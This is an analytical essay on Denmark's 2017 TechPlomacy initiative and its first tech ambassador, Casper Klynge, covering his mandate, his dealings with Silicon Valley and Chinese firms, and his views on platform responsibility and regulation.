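# Denmark's TechPlomacy initiative and Casper Klynge, the first tech ambassador

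## Why Denmark appointed an ambassador to technology companies in 2017

In 2017, Denmark decided to treat technology as a matter of foreign and security policy, an approach it called TechPlomacy, short for technological diplomacy. The best-known part of the initiative is the tech ambassador, who represents the Danish government to technology companies and in international talks on technology, whereas an ordinary ambassador represents it to one country. Casper Klynge, a career diplomat, was the first to hold the post and worked from Silicon Valley, with further staff in Copenhagen and Beijing. Governments had long dealt with large companies through trade ministries, regulators and investment agencies, but giving the job to an ambassador was new, because that rank is tied in international law to relations between states.

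### What an ambassador does, and what a company can receive

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) sets out the rules for ambassadors, codifying practice that had been stable for over 200 years. Article 3 gives a diplomatic mission five main functions. The mission represents the sending state, protects that state's interests and citizens, negotiates with the receiving government, learns about conditions in the country by lawful means and reports them home, and promotes friendly relations, including trade.

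Accreditation is the formal acceptance of an ambassador by the state or international organisation that receives them. Under the convention, the sending state must first obtain the host's agreement to the person it has chosen, and the host may refuse without giving reasons. The ambassador then presents credentials and takes up the post. If the host later declares the ambassador *persona non grata*, again without having to give reasons, the sending state must recall them or end their functions. The host's police may not arrest an accredited ambassador or enter the embassy without permission, and its courts may not try the ambassador for a crime.

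An ambassador to a company can do much of what an ambassador to a state does. A Danish diplomat can learn what Google is planning and report it to Copenhagen, much as a colleague in Berlin reports on Germany. The diplomat can also bring Danish complaints to executives and try to attract investment. Negotiation is more limited because companies cannot conclude treaties, though they can sign contracts or promise to change a product.

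Diplomatic accreditation does not carry over to companies. Apple, for example, cannot protect a diplomat from arrest or expel one from California. A 2024 job advertisement from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, *Tech Advisor in Silicon Valley*, places the office at Denmark's consulate general there, so the legal standing of its staff depends on the United States government, not on any company. The companies have no obligation to the ambassador and can ignore requests to talk.

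### From announcement to appointment

Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, announced the post at a Copenhagen conference on the foreign service of the future, attended by about 200 people from business, research, the press and other foreign services. McGinty, on the Knowledge Exchange blog, dates the announcement to 26 January 2017. In the ministry's announcement, which Diplomatic Portal reprinted, the title was still "digitisation ambassador". In it, Samuelsen argued that Google, IBM, Apple and Microsoft had more economic strength and more effect on everyday life than many countries where Denmark has embassies.

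The next day the newspaper *Politiken* published an interview in which Samuelsen went further and called the companies "a type of new nations", as translated in The Local's *In world first, Denmark to name a digital ambassador* (2017). English-language outlets differed on how Denmark should respond. The Local wrote that Samuelsen wanted to "confront" the fact, while The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to appoint world's first digital ambassador* used "address" and *Denmark to appoint ambassador to Google, Apple and Microsoft*, from the Australian broadcaster SBS, used "deal with". The verb mattered because it was far from clear at that point whether the ambassador would court the companies or put pressure on them.

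It was also unclear how substantial the ambassador's office would be. Martin Marcussen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, told The Copenhagen Post that the job sounded like that of Denmark's Arctic ambassador: a title, a travel budget and one person, from whom "one can't expect too much". Samuelsen rejected this within weeks. In *TechPlomacy*, a February essay in HuffPost, the minister wrote "Make no mistake: This is not symbolic", promised resources in Copenhagen and abroad, and announced a trip to Silicon Valley for the following week.

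The ministry named Klynge on Friday 26 May, The Local reported. He was then ambassador to Indonesia, Timor-Leste, Papua New Guinea and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to Øresund Startups' *Denmark appoints new tech ambassador*. He had earlier served in Kosovo, Darfur and Afghanistan's Helmand province, according to Mountain View Voice's *Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018). In its press release, which NordenBladet carried, the ministry stressed his experience in security policy, development and export promotion, and added that he had written about digitisation. He started on 1 September.

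### The part played by data centres

Denmark's wish to attract data centres played a part in the appointment. Facebook had announced a data centre in Odense only a week before the January conference. The Local reported that the foreign ministry had worked behind the scenes on that deal for three years, and that its investment agency, Invest in Denmark, had spent another three years on Apple's data centre in Viborg. NPR's *Denmark's Foreign Service Will Soon Send An Ambassador To The Tech World* put the two investments at more than $1 billion and reported critics' view that the foreign minister, Samuelsen, was using the momentum to attract more. In *Denmark to Appoint a 'Silicon Valley Ambassador'*, Vanian (2017) summarised an interview with *The Washington Post* in which Samuelsen cited the Facebook and Apple deals as examples of the projects the ambassador should work on. The Danish government's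 strategy for economic diplomacy, *Regeringens strategi for økonomisk diplomati*, also includes techplomacy among its tools for creating value for Danish business.

Investment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Denmark had already attracted both data centres without a tech ambassador, using an existing agency. The technology journalist Emma Woollacott, whose criticism McGinty reports, cited the Facebook deal as a sign that relations with the companies were already good, and questioned why the post was needed. If data centres had been the only aim, an ambassador would indeed have added little, and Samuelsen would have had no reason to raise privacy and the handling of personal data, which do little to attract investment. Samuelsen told NPR that the post was neither a sales gimmick nor a way around diplomacy between states. The most plausible account is that the ministry learned from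 the data centres what patient contact with a large company could achieve, and then wanted the same kind of contact for other purposes.

### The mandate

The Danish government first set out those purposes in full in June 2017, in its Foreign and Security Policy Strategy for 2017-18. Samuelsen and the development minister, Ulla Tørnæs, presented the strategy on 14 June, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Government presents new foreign policy strategy* (2017). Technological diplomacy was one of its five priorities, alongside security, Brexit, the Arctic, and migration and terrorism. The government wrote that it was making digitalisation and technological development a strategic priority of foreign policy, one that "reaches beyond the purely commercial". However, the passage appears in a chapter on economic and technological diplomacy, a few paragraphs after export promotion and free trade.

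The tech ambassador was to be the "spearhead" of closer high-level relations with the technology world, based in Silicon Valley but responsible for tech diplomacy worldwide. Staff in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen would support the ambassador, as would digitalisation advisers in selected countries and Denmark's seven innovation centres abroad, which connect Danish firms and researchers with foreign technology and capital. The tech diplomats and the centres were to act as "eyes and ears" for the whole of the central administration. Embassies have long done this kind of reporting, but here it was meant for the health, transport and tax ministries as much as for the foreign ministry.

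*What is TechPlomacy?*, published later by the ministry's Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, gives three reasons for the initiative. First, new technology drives many of the largest changes in society. Automation alters jobs, social media alters elections, and tax systems built for factories and shops fail to cover digital business models. Second, the multinational companies behind this technology have gained economic and political power that matches or exceeds that of states, while policymakers struggle to keep up. Third, technologies such as artificial intelligence, cyber security and 5G mobile networks have begun to shape geopolitics.

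Geopolitics became one of these reasons only later. Samuelsen's February essay gave two reasons for making technology a foreign policy priority. Denmark could not form its technology policy in isolation, and it had something to offer, since it ranked first in the European Commission's 2016 index of digital economies. The essay mentions cyber security and drones, but as subjects on which embassies could send useful information home. It does not mention rivalry between great powers over technology.

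The office derives two tasks from its three reasons. The first is to talk directly with companies, raising the concerns and questions of Danish authorities and trying to influence the direction of the companies' technology. The second is to influence international rules on technology through alliances, multilateral bodies and partnerships that include companies and civil society. The subjects include disinformation, terrorist content, digital taxation, privacy and responsible artificial intelligence, as well as more specialised questions on self-driving cars or gene editing when a Danish authority has one. In GovInsider's *Meet the world's first Tech Ambassador*, Klynge said he had a mandate "to disagree, to convince, and to express concern". He also described overhauling the foreign ministry as part of his job, which the official text does not mention.

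### Companies measured against countries

Much of the case for the post was based on the companies' size. Samuelsen told *Politiken* that Apple and Google, ranked by market value, would only just miss a place in the G20, the group of major economies. Reuters' *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017) similarly compared Denmark's 2016 gross domestic product of $310 billion with the market values of Facebook ($437 billion) and the software company Oracle ($185 billion).

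The trouble is that these are different quantities. GDP is a flow, the value that everyone in a country adds through production in one year. Market value is a stock, the price investors put today on a claim to all of a company's future profits. To compare them, one has to convert one into the other. Suppose, crudely, that investors want a return of 5% a year and expect no growth. A price of $437 billion then corresponds to profits of about $22 billion a year:

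$$0.05 \times 437 \approx 22, \qquad \frac{22}{310} \approx 7\%$$

On this conversion, Facebook comes to about 7% of Denmark's GDP, not 140%. Equivalently, an annual income of $310 billion would be worth $6.2 trillion, about 14 times Facebook's value. The 7% is rough, but neither of the two corrections it needs would bring it close to 140%. GDP includes wages, which profits leave out, so 7% is too low for what Facebook added to the economy. It is also too high for what the company was earning in 2017, because investors were paying for future growth as well.

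Revenue looks like a fairer measure because, like GDP, it is a flow. SBS noted that Apple's yearly revenue was comparable to the GDP of Chile or Portugal, and that the company had just reported a record quarter of $78.4 billion. Denmark's GDP is almost the same, at $77.5 billion a quarter. But Apple's record quarter included Christmas, and its revenue includes what it pays the makers of its screens and chips, whereas GDP subtracts what producers buy from one another.

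Such figures can show that a handful of firms command sums that are large relative to a small state's economy, but not that the firms have a state's kind of power, since Facebook levies no taxes and has no police. The figures also don't measure influence on life in Denmark, which Samuelsen cared about most. A company could earn very little there and still carry most of the country's political conversation. The 2017 strategy is more careful than the speeches, stating that technology companies affect Danes' daily life, work and even security to an extent that "perhaps" exceeds the influence of many countries. That claim doesn't depend on GDP comparisons, and it is hard to dispute because most of the world's states affect an ordinary Danish household far less than Google does.

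### The objection about equal status

Marcussen told NPR that the main worry was that asking an ambassador to communicate with transnational companies implies that they "have the same status as sovereign states". Marcussen considered this questionable in principle and in practice because public and private bodies follow different logics. Woollacott called the appointment a worrying precedent and thought that Denmark could have hired knowledgeable staff without granting the industry a "unique political status". Marianne Dahl Steensen, head of Microsoft's Danish office, welcomed the post but told *Politiken* that an industry "can hardly be equated with a nation".

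Samuelsen replied that talking to a company did not mean agreeing with it or retreating from ordinary diplomacy. Denmark would agree with the companies on some things and disagree on others, as it does with foreign governments, and he called both "good reasons for dialogue". The ambassador would also meet universities, cities and civil society. Klynge later told Mountain View Voice that because nobody asks why Denmark needs an embassy to the United States, there was no reason to question one to an industry that may have more influence than many countries.

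A better defence than either of these is that the tech ambassador can be seen as an envoy for technology, who meets companies because they matter to that subject. The Christian Science Monitor's *Denmark's envoy to the global 'other'* pointed out that many governments already had envoys for climate change, terrorism or migration, and nobody supposes that an envoy for terrorism raises terrorists to the level of states. The law supports this reading, since companies do not accredit diplomats. The balance of authority supports it too. In May 2017 France's data protection authority fined Facebook €150,000, which it could not have done to a foreign government. The sum was trivial for Facebook, as those who wanted a second channel would stress, but Facebook had no right to fine the regulator.

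The objection does apply to the rhetoric. Denmark chose the phrases "new nations" and "embassy" to make the post sound important, but they implied that companies were the equals of states, which Denmark had no need to concede. It is harder to say whether companies gained anything from this. A title that flatters executives may also help a diplomat get meetings with them.

### Whether Denmark was first

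Since 2017, Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has presented Klynge as the world's first tech ambassador, and it still sums up its record with the words "In 2017, we were first". Australia has a competing claim. In November 2016 its foreign minister, Julie Bishop, announced the appointment of Tobias Feakin as Ambassador for Cyber Affairs. Feakin took office in January 2017, the month Samuelsen first announced the Danish post and nearly eight months before Klynge began work.

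The two jobs involved different counterparts, since a cyber ambassador such as Feakin deals mainly with other governments. Feakin was to help neighbouring countries build up their cyber security, argue against state censorship of the internet and promote access to it. SBS reported that Feakin spent the first weeks on meetings with counterparts in the region and on grants for security projects in the Indo-Pacific. An extract on the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *digital ambassador* page called it unclear how far, if at all, Feakin would deal directly with Google or Facebook.

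*Denmark blazes digital ambassador trail* (Gadd, 2017) names an earlier candidate for the first digital ambassador, the film producer David Puttnam, who was Ireland's "national digital champion" from 2012. But Puttnam's task was to help carry out Ireland's own digital strategy, so his role was only slightly like a diplomatic post. Feakin is a stronger candidate, because Australia had an ambassador for a digital subject before Denmark did. Denmark's claim therefore holds only in a narrower form than the ministry usually gives it. Denmark was apparently the first country to make technology companies one of an ambassador's main counterparts.

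## How Klynge's office worked and how companies received it, 2017 to 2020

Klynge started in the autumn of 2017 with no earlier post to copy. He told the Mozilla Foundation's Internet Health Report that he was running "an embassy startup", and that he and the companies had no shared understanding of what such an embassy was for. Most of the public evidence on how the work went comes from Klynge himself. The main account is Adam Satariano's *The World's First Ambassador to the Tech Industry* (2019), a *New York Times* profile reprinted on the website of the businessman Fernando Fischmann. It also relies heavily on an interview with Klynge, and few of his stories from these years have a second witness.

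### Staff and offices

About 55 people in Denmark applied for the ambassador's job. By September 2019 Klynge had a team of about 11, with seven people in California, three in Denmark and one in China. The main office was in Palo Alto.

Sixteen months earlier, The Washington Diplomat's *Denmark's First-Ever Ambassador to Silicon Valley Tackles Promise and Pitfalls* (2018) had given higher figures, with roughly a dozen people in Silicon Valley, four in Copenhagen and three in Beijing, and a presence in Nairobi on the way. The office may have shrunk, or the two publications may have counted differently. Denmark also had a consulate general and an innovation centre in Palo Alto, according to Diplomatic Courier's *The Rise of the Tech Ambassador* (2018), and the higher figure may include some of their staff. On either count the office was small, but much larger than the one person with a travel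 budget that Marcussen had predicted.

Klynge told The Washington Diplomat that trade and investment took up "perhaps only 5 or 10 percent" of his time. He described the office as a clearinghouse that looked into the industry and sent home what it learned. He spent about half the year travelling to places including China, India and European countries. In November 2018 he met experts at a round table in New Delhi, recorded in Brookings India's *Discussion with H.E. Casper Klynge, Denmark's tech ambassador* (2018).

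### From a ministry's question to a cable home

In principle, the office worked like any other embassy. When an authority in Copenhagen had a question or complaint, the diplomats took it to a company and reported back in writing. The example of self-driving cars shows how much of this process outsiders can see.

The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador lists what to expect from autonomous vehicles among the questions it took up for Danish authorities, though it doesn't say which authority asked. A ministry that hears about a product before it arrives has time to think about the rules. Klynge's example, in GovInsider, was Uber, which had entered a market that was unprepared for it.

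There seems to be no published record of a particular meeting about self-driving cars, or of the company involved. There is slightly more evidence of talks about deepfakes, which are fake video or sound recordings made with artificial intelligence. In an interview for the Danish journal *Udenrigs* (Rubin and Bojesen 2019, *Dansk diplomati efter den teknologiske revolution*), Klynge said his team was discussing deepfakes with several companies, which he did not name, because he feared what deepfakes could do to public debate before an election. He said he used such meetings to ask what companies were doing to counter the misuse of their platforms and to tell them what the Danish government expected of them.

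Satariano reported that the team sent government leaders diplomatic cables, which are confidential reports from a post to its own government, about what was going on inside the companies. It also sent reports on cyber security, health data and autonomous vehicles, though the public doesn't know what the material on autonomous vehicles contained. The office also published a podcast, *Techplomacy Talk*. In *Undercurrents*, Horton (2019) presents a joint episode for which Robin Niblett, then director of the London think tank Chatham House, travelled to California.

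Satariano wrote that Danish officials could use the office's cables "to inform policymaking", but there appears to be no published case from 2017 to 2020 in which a ministry changed a rule or a plan because of one. This is weak evidence that the cables had no influence, since they were confidential and civil servants rarely say where an idea came from. But it means outsiders cannot check how well the office carried out the "eyes and ears" part of its mandate.

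### Access to executives

Klynge had no credentials to present, so he could not count on even one formal reception at the top of a company. Two years into the job, he had never met Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Sundar Pichai of Google or Tim Cook of Apple. That alone would not be a serious failure, because ambassadors in Washington also spend most of their time with people well below the president, but Klynge had trouble at lower levels of the companies too.

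Klynge told Satariano that it took him nine months to get a meeting with a senior executive at one of the biggest technology companies. The two sides had agreed beforehand to discuss subjects including tax, cyber security and misinformation. When Klynge arrived, the company offered him a tour of its headquarters. The executive turned up later, complained briefly about European regulation, said there was no time for the meeting and left. As Klynge was leaving, the executive phoned and asked him to wait. Klynge thought the executive had reconsidered and went back to the conference room, where the executive gave him a bag with a company T-shirt and cap.

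Klynge also described the nine-month wait to Rubin and Bojesen, and called it a real democratic problem because his government had urgent matters to raise. He said the arrogance in some executive corridors had shaken him. The two accounts agree, but both come from Klynge. He never named the company, so the executive's version is missing, and it is not known whether the cause was contempt or poor planning. The nine-month wait is more revealing than the T-shirt, because a delay that long is hard to attribute to one person's bad manners.

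Some of the friction came from European Union regulation more than from Klynge or Denmark. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, and Klynge joked to Rubin and Bojesen that he would be fairly wealthy if he had a krone for every scolding he got about it. Companies that depended on data complained most, though he noticed more understanding over the following year and a half. He also often had to explain to executives that he worked separately from Margrethe Vestager, the Danish politician who was then the EU's competition commissioner and had fined technology companies billions of dollars. Executives in California probably saw a Danish official asking about tax as a representative of the EU.

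Priya Guha, formerly Britain's consul general in San Francisco, told Satariano that economic ties were a top priority for the diplomats whom governments sent to the tech industry. Companies used to talking with diplomats about investment could well be puzzled by one who wanted to discuss terrorist content. Facebook's spokesman, Peter Münster, said the company had needed "a few meetings" to understand the purpose of Klynge's role, but now had a good and constructive dialogue with him, in which he gave both criticism and praise.

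Microsoft was the most welcoming of the large companies. Its president, Brad Smith, said he spoke regularly with Klynge, called him one of the best-informed people to compare notes with, and thought the appointment gave Denmark "outsized influence". Smith was not a detached observer, since Klynge had singled him out as accessible in 2018 and Microsoft later hired Klynge. Google and Apple declined to comment to Satariano, and Amazon did not respond. This does not show that they refused to talk to Klynge, but three of the five American companies Satariano approached left no account of what they thought of him.

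When companies turned him away, Klynge spent time with lower-ranking employees, former employees, people at smaller competitors, civil society groups and government officials. This may even have been a better way to gather information, since an engineer often knows more about a product than a vice-president does, and someone who has left the company can speak more freely. Such sources have their own biases, because a rival wants the big company to look bad and a former employee may have a grievance. A larger drawback is that none of them can commit the company to anything, so the approach helped with the reporting half of Klynge's job but did much less for the other half, which was changing what companies did.

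### Beijing and the Chinese companies

Klynge told Satariano he was surprised to find Chinese companies more open to discussing political issues than American ones. Satariano reported no example, which makes the remark hard to weigh. Chinese firms deal with officials constantly and may have found a diplomat less strange. They could also discuss politics with a Danish visitor without risk to themselves.

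Little else about the Beijing post is public. Globalnyt, a Danish news site on global development, reported that Ida Jeng would move to Beijing on 29 January, apparently in 2018, to lead the work in Asia as senior tech adviser. Jeng had been running a United Nations humanitarian data lab in Nairobi and described the new job as exploring how technology could help with global challenges. Martin Rune Hoxer, head of Denmark's innovation centre in Shanghai, told FST Government in 2021 that the ambassador's representatives in Beijing worked in the Danish embassy and had the same mandate as colleagues elsewhere.

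One difference in China was that the work also involved the authorities. Klynge said in VentureBeat's *Tech giants, small countries, and the future of techplomacy* (2019) that he met both officials and companies on his trips, and that on the next one he would see the internet company Tencent and several blockchain and health care firms. Denmark also used the post to watch how China used facial recognition and the social credit system on its own population. Klynge compared having a presence there to keeping embassies in the many countries whose governments Denmark disagrees with. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* no longer lists an office in Beijing.

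### Where a small country's leverage came from

The Danish market gave Klynge very little to bargain with. Satariano put Denmark's share of Facebook's 2.4 billion users at under 0.3%. Even if every one of the country's 5.8 million inhabitants had had an account, the share would have been

$$\frac{5.8}{2400} \approx 0.24\%$$

or about one user in 400. Danes are richer than the average Facebook user and so worth more to advertisers, which would make their share of revenue higher than that. It would still be a small share, and a threat to shut Facebook out of Denmark would in any case have hurt Danish users and businesses more than the company.

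Denmark also had a say in EU rules on privacy, competition, content, tax and misinformation. The EU had about 500 million consumers, so its rules reached roughly 86 times as many people as Danish ones. This was probably the best reason for a company to take Klynge seriously. But Denmark was one of 28 members at the time, and the ambassador did not cast its vote. Companies that wanted to shape EU law could also lobby in Brussels, as the large ones did. Klynge could offer them a hearing with one government that they might hope to have on their side. He told The Washington Diplomat that Denmark could help find the right balance because it favoured light-touch regulation.

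Publicity was the other resource. Andrew Cooper, a political scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Satariano that small states have long needed unusual ways to get attention, and mentioned the Maldives' underwater cabinet meetings and Sweden's embassy in the video game *Second Life*. An ambassador to Silicon Valley fits this pattern, and the international press wrote about Klynge a great deal. He thought that pressure from governments, the media, civil society and perhaps employees would eventually move the executives. But publicity is awkward for a diplomat to use. Naming the company that gave him the T-shirt would have embarrassed it, and the company might have refused to meet him again.

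Klynge saw some advantages in Denmark's size. He told VentureBeat that a small country could experiment more easily, and that nobody could accuse a country as connected as Denmark of technophobia. But he also said that "we'll never win the fight with the big tech companies", so Denmark needed to work with other countries. In April 2019 he and his Australian colleague brought together more than 20 countries in San Francisco and took the ambassadors by bus to meetings at Microsoft, Facebook, Apple, Google and the security firm Symantec. Klynge told Rubin and Bojesen that the purpose was partly to learn about cyber threats and partly to tell the industry, as a group of like-minded countries, to take responsibility. He did not mention any promises the companies made that day.

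### The video from Morocco

Satariano's profile describes one concrete success, which followed the murder of two hikers in Morocco's High Atlas mountains in December 2018. The victims were the Danish student Louisa Vesterager Jespersen and the Norwegian Maren Ueland. When a video that appeared to show one of the murders spread on social media, Klynge quickly spoke with representatives of Facebook and Google, which owns YouTube, to get them to remove it.

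HSToday, an American site on homeland security, reported around 21 December, four days after the bodies were found, that the video was gone from Facebook and YouTube but uncensored photographs were still on Twitter. The timing fits Klynge's account, but it does not show that he caused the companies to remove the video, because at least two other things were happening at the same time.

Denmark also had a channel to Facebook through the police in the same case. In an answer to parliament on 1 February 2019 (Danish Ministry of Justice, *REU Alm.del*, 2019), the justice minister wrote that Facebook had willingly cooperated with the police to remove the video and limit its spread. The minister also described a unit in the police intelligence service that finds violent extremist material online and reports it to the companies that host it. The minister did not mention the tech ambassador, but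 that may mean little, since the question was whether Facebook should have the legal liability of a publisher.

The other was the companies' own moderation. Fishman (2019), who worked at Facebook, wrote in the *Texas National Security Review* that in the first nine months of 2018 the company took down 14.3 million items linked to the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and allied groups. Outside sources had flagged only 41,000 of them:

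$$\frac{41{,}000}{14{,}300{,}000} \approx 0.3\%$$

Facebook therefore found more than 99% of what it removed in this category without outside help. Several of the Moroccan suspects had declared allegiance to the Islamic State in another video, so footage of the murder was the kind of material the company was already looking for. However, the figure does not include material that Facebook missed, and a call from an ambassador would matter most for a new video that the company had failed to recognise.

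Klynge's effect can't be isolated without knowing when he called, when each company first learned of the video from someone else, and when the copies came down. None of these times seem to be public. Klynge may well have saved some hours by reaching a person with the authority to act, which would matter to a family waiting for a video to be removed. Facebook and YouTube would probably have removed the video even if Denmark had had no tech ambassador.

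The removal was also incomplete. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, said that people had posted the video on her Facebook page and that her staff had taken it down several times (Kasraoui, *Norway's PM Asks Internet Users Not to Share Imlil 'Murder Video'*, 26 December 2018). Private messages are much harder for a company to police than public posts, and in March 2019 Danish prosecutors charged 14 people with sharing the video, usually through Facebook Messenger or other social networks (The Local, *Danish police prosecute 14 for sharing Morocco hikers 'murder video'*, 2019).

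Three years later strangers were still sending the footage to Jespersen's mother and sister. Arab News' *Beheading video outrage prompts Danish crackdown on illegal Facebook posts* (2022) linked their treatment to a planned Danish law that would give social media companies 24 hours to remove illegal posts. The government conceded in the Danish Ministry of Justice's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 10 (B 150) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2022) that it was uncertain whether the law would cover Messenger. The police did the long-term work on the video. In June 2022 they were still sending removal requests whenever they learned of new copies, and the South-East Jutland force had two open cases arising from a complaint that Google and Facebook had failed to stop the sharing, according to the Danish Ministry of Justice's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 9 (B 150) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2022). The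 police had set up their own contact point for social media companies in late 2019.

### Other claimed results, and the cost

Klynge also claimed that Denmark had influenced other governments. He told Rubin and Bojesen that it had a concrete influence on international cooperation through its reply to a report by a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, and that it had just launched a joint vision with France for Europe in the digital age. The reply and the vision are both documents, and he did not point to a decision that followed from either. He also said that Denmark had inspired countries such as Australia, Germany and France to appoint ambassadors for technology. Denmark can't have inspired the creation of Australia's post, because Feakin was appointed before Klynge.

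Klynge claimed less influence over the companies. He told VentureBeat that executives were less averse to the word "regulation" than they had been two years earlier, but he attributed this to the scandals over elections and personal data. He said his performance target was to bring more countries and companies into the discussions. That is easy to count, but it only measures activity, because companies can take part without changing what they do.

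David Tarp, Klynge's political adviser, told Mountain View Voice in 2018 that it was "up to us" to prove that the concept worked. Some of the later assessment came from the office's own side, including Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard (2020), who set out the initiative's lessons as practitioners in *Diplomacy in the Digital Age*. The office's cost is even harder to judge than its results, because parliament's published papers don't appear to contain a separate budget for it in these years. The Danish government provided Klynge's housing, but the price is not on record. He said this was because he could not otherwise have afforded to live in Silicon Valley.

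## What Klynge said about the power and duties of technology companies

Klynge's effect on the companies is hard to trace, but the argument he put to them is well documented. He made it piecemeal in interviews between 2017 and 2019, and then in a 2020 article with two colleagues. He argued, roughly, that large technology companies act in foreign policy whether or not they intend to, so diplomats have to deal with them directly. He also argued that influence on that scale brings responsibility, and that elected governments should set the limits.

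### Companies as foreign policy actors

In 2017 Klynge told GovInsider that technology companies were "foreign policy actors in their own right". Two years later he told Satariano that they were no longer merely commercial and had become "de facto foreign policy actors".

The phrase could mean that a company pursues aims abroad, as a government does, or only that its products affect what happens abroad. Nearly all of Klynge's evidence is about effects. In May 2018 he told The Washington Diplomat that companies could not "just claim neutrality", because how they set up their platforms has a real impact on people. In October 2019 he told VentureBeat that he thought some of their platforms had played a part in things that endangered democracy, but that he did not think the companies were deliberately trying to undermine it.

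Klynge only needs to point to the companies' effects, since a government worried about an election has little reason to care about their motives. But effects alone don't call for diplomacy, because a failed harvest affects foreign policy too. Talking to a company is worthwhile because it can be persuaded to change its product.

Klynge had also heard the objection that powerful multinationals are nothing new. In response, he told VentureBeat that technology companies were unusually broad, since one company could run a search engine, develop self-driving cars and collect data at many levels. That describes Google better than Facebook, and it doesn't show that technology companies have more influence than oil companies once had. Their breadth is a better argument for having one office follow the whole company, so that the transport and health ministries don't each have to learn about it from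 scratch.

Klynge argued for sending diplomats partly on historical grounds. He told Rubin and Bojesen in 2019 that diplomats had always gone to the centres of change, which were now Silicon Valley, Seoul and Shenzhen. According to Brookings India, he told the New Delhi round table in November 2018 that TechPlomacy was a response to the companies' growing influence and could supply the outside pressure they needed. These arguments support regular contact but not necessarily an ambassador, as Klynge conceded in May 2018. When The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, asked for his advice to other governments, he said, "You don't need a tech ambassador, but we do need a tech dialogue."

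### Responsibility in proportion to influence

Klynge told The National that Denmark pressed companies to assume "a responsibility proportional to their influence", and he used almost the same words in Monocle's *Briefing / Global*. The principle sensibly places more responsibility on Google than on a start-up, but it is too general to determine whether a platform that doubles its users owes the public twice as many moderators, more openness about its systems or something else.

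Klynge gave two reasons why companies should do more than obey the law. He told VentureBeat that the companies were products of Western values and so should defend those values, and that any North American or European company should put support for democracy or human rights first in its mission statement. This reason does not apply to Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, which his mandate also covered. His second reason was self-interest. He said in Mountain View Voice that many Silicon Valley companies had badly underestimated the commercial cost of not playing by the rules. That reason applies to Chinese companies too, but only as long as bad conduct is expensive. Klynge himself told The Washington Diplomat that "the jury is still out" on whether companies would stay engaged once the headlines died down.

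### Who should set the limits

Klynge wanted companies to work with governments in a way that protected "our ability to set the democratic boundaries", as he put it to Monocle. Jeppe Kofod, who was foreign minister by 2019, told Satariano more bluntly that the post existed to make sure democratic governments set the boundaries for the industry "and not the other way around".

Klynge was less clear about how governments should do it. In The National, he said that governments would not be able to regulate, because technology changed too fast, and that the industry could not regulate itself either. The Washington Diplomat reported in the same month that he thought voluntary self-regulation was possible, because companies lose trust, and therefore profit, when privacy is breached. These views are compatible if governments set outer limits and companies handle the details, but he did not say which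 duties belonged to governments and which to companies.

Klynge was making a more specific request by October 2019, when he told VentureBeat that the basic requirement for good regulation was transparency. He wanted mechanisms that would let lawmakers understand enough of how the systems worked to write sensible rules, though he did not want companies to open up their algorithms. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Kent Walker of Google were by then calling for regulation themselves. Klynge welcomed this but left open whether some of it was window dressing.

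This is probably the most useful part of his argument, because without transparency a government cannot check whether a company is keeping a voluntary promise or obeying a law. But Klynge did not say whether the law should compel companies to disclose information. If companies choose what to reveal, lawmakers depend for information on the firms they are supposed to limit.

### From "playing nice" to "the honeymoon is over"

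In the summer of 2017 Klynge talked mostly about partnership. He told GovInsider that Denmark wanted companies' advice on cyber security and could work with them on clean energy for data centres. He also noted approvingly that some had volunteered to discuss keeping terrorist groups offline. But in July he told Johnson (2017), in *As US high tech surges, Silicon Valley becomes a diplomatic outpost*, that he did not know what the companies would say when he approached them.

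A year later he told Mountain View Voice that anyone comparing his public statements with those from eight months earlier would see "a change in rhetoric, simply because in the beginning we were playing nice". He attributed the change to his trouble getting access, which had led the office to test other approaches.

Mountain View Voice and Monocle put more weight on the scandals, above all Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users and their friends. If the scandals caused the change, Klynge's sharper tone would reflect what he had learned about how the companies behaved, rather than a tactic he adopted because politeness had not got him access to them.

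His other statements from that spring fit the tactical explanation somewhat better. He spoke to The Washington Diplomat during the scandal, yet he expected new technology to do good in 99% of cases. He even saw some hypocrisy in the outrage, since users should have known that Facebook collected their data. He worried that a few such cases would turn the public against technology in general. In an interview with the security company Bitdefender, apparently later in 2018, he called the scandal "a blessing in disguise", because people had been asking why Denmark needed a tech ambassador and now they could see why. But tactics can't fully explain what he said. He told Mountain View Voice that he was surprised to hear executives say, in the middle of the affair, that it had nothing to do with them.

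By 2019 Klynge was telling Rubin and Bojesen that there was often a need to bang the table, and VentureBeat that "the honeymoon is over". His tone had changed more than his demands. From the start he had claimed a mandate to disagree, and even in the VentureBeat interview he called the industry's own proposals for regulation a positive step.

### Disinformation, data, cyber security and artificial intelligence

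Klynge told the Internet Health Report in 2018 that his mandate included giving companies a sense of responsibility for reducing "fake news", election interference and online radicalisation. In 2019 he told Rubin and Bojesen that the government expected platforms to do everything in their power to protect democratic institutions. That standard is demanding but vague, because it leaves open which posts should come down and who decides that a political claim is false. Meeting it could also give platforms more control over political debate, even though Denmark was worried about the companies' power to begin with.

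Klynge was more specific about privacy. He told The Washington Diplomat that people had "a fundamental ownership" over the data they generate, and that the GDPR would let them undo earlier choices about its commercial use. "Ownership" overstates the law, which gives people rights such as access and deletion but doesn't make the data their property. Asked how Facebook could protect its users while earning money from their personal information, he said he didn't know, though he thought a company should be able to do both. He told Bitdefender that platforms must build data protection into their products. He also acknowledged that the Danish authorities hold a great deal of data on the population, which raises its own ethical questions. In 2019 he welcomed a similar privacy law in California as a sign that Europe's rules were spreading.

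Klynge backed voluntary rules most clearly on cyber security. He told Rubin and Bojesen that Denmark supported the 11 existing norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, which are non-binding and were negotiated by states at the United Nations. He wanted to keep them, build on them and bring companies into the discussion. He told The National that whether the rules written after the Second World War could cope with cyber attacks was "the million-dollar question", and he did not try to answer it.

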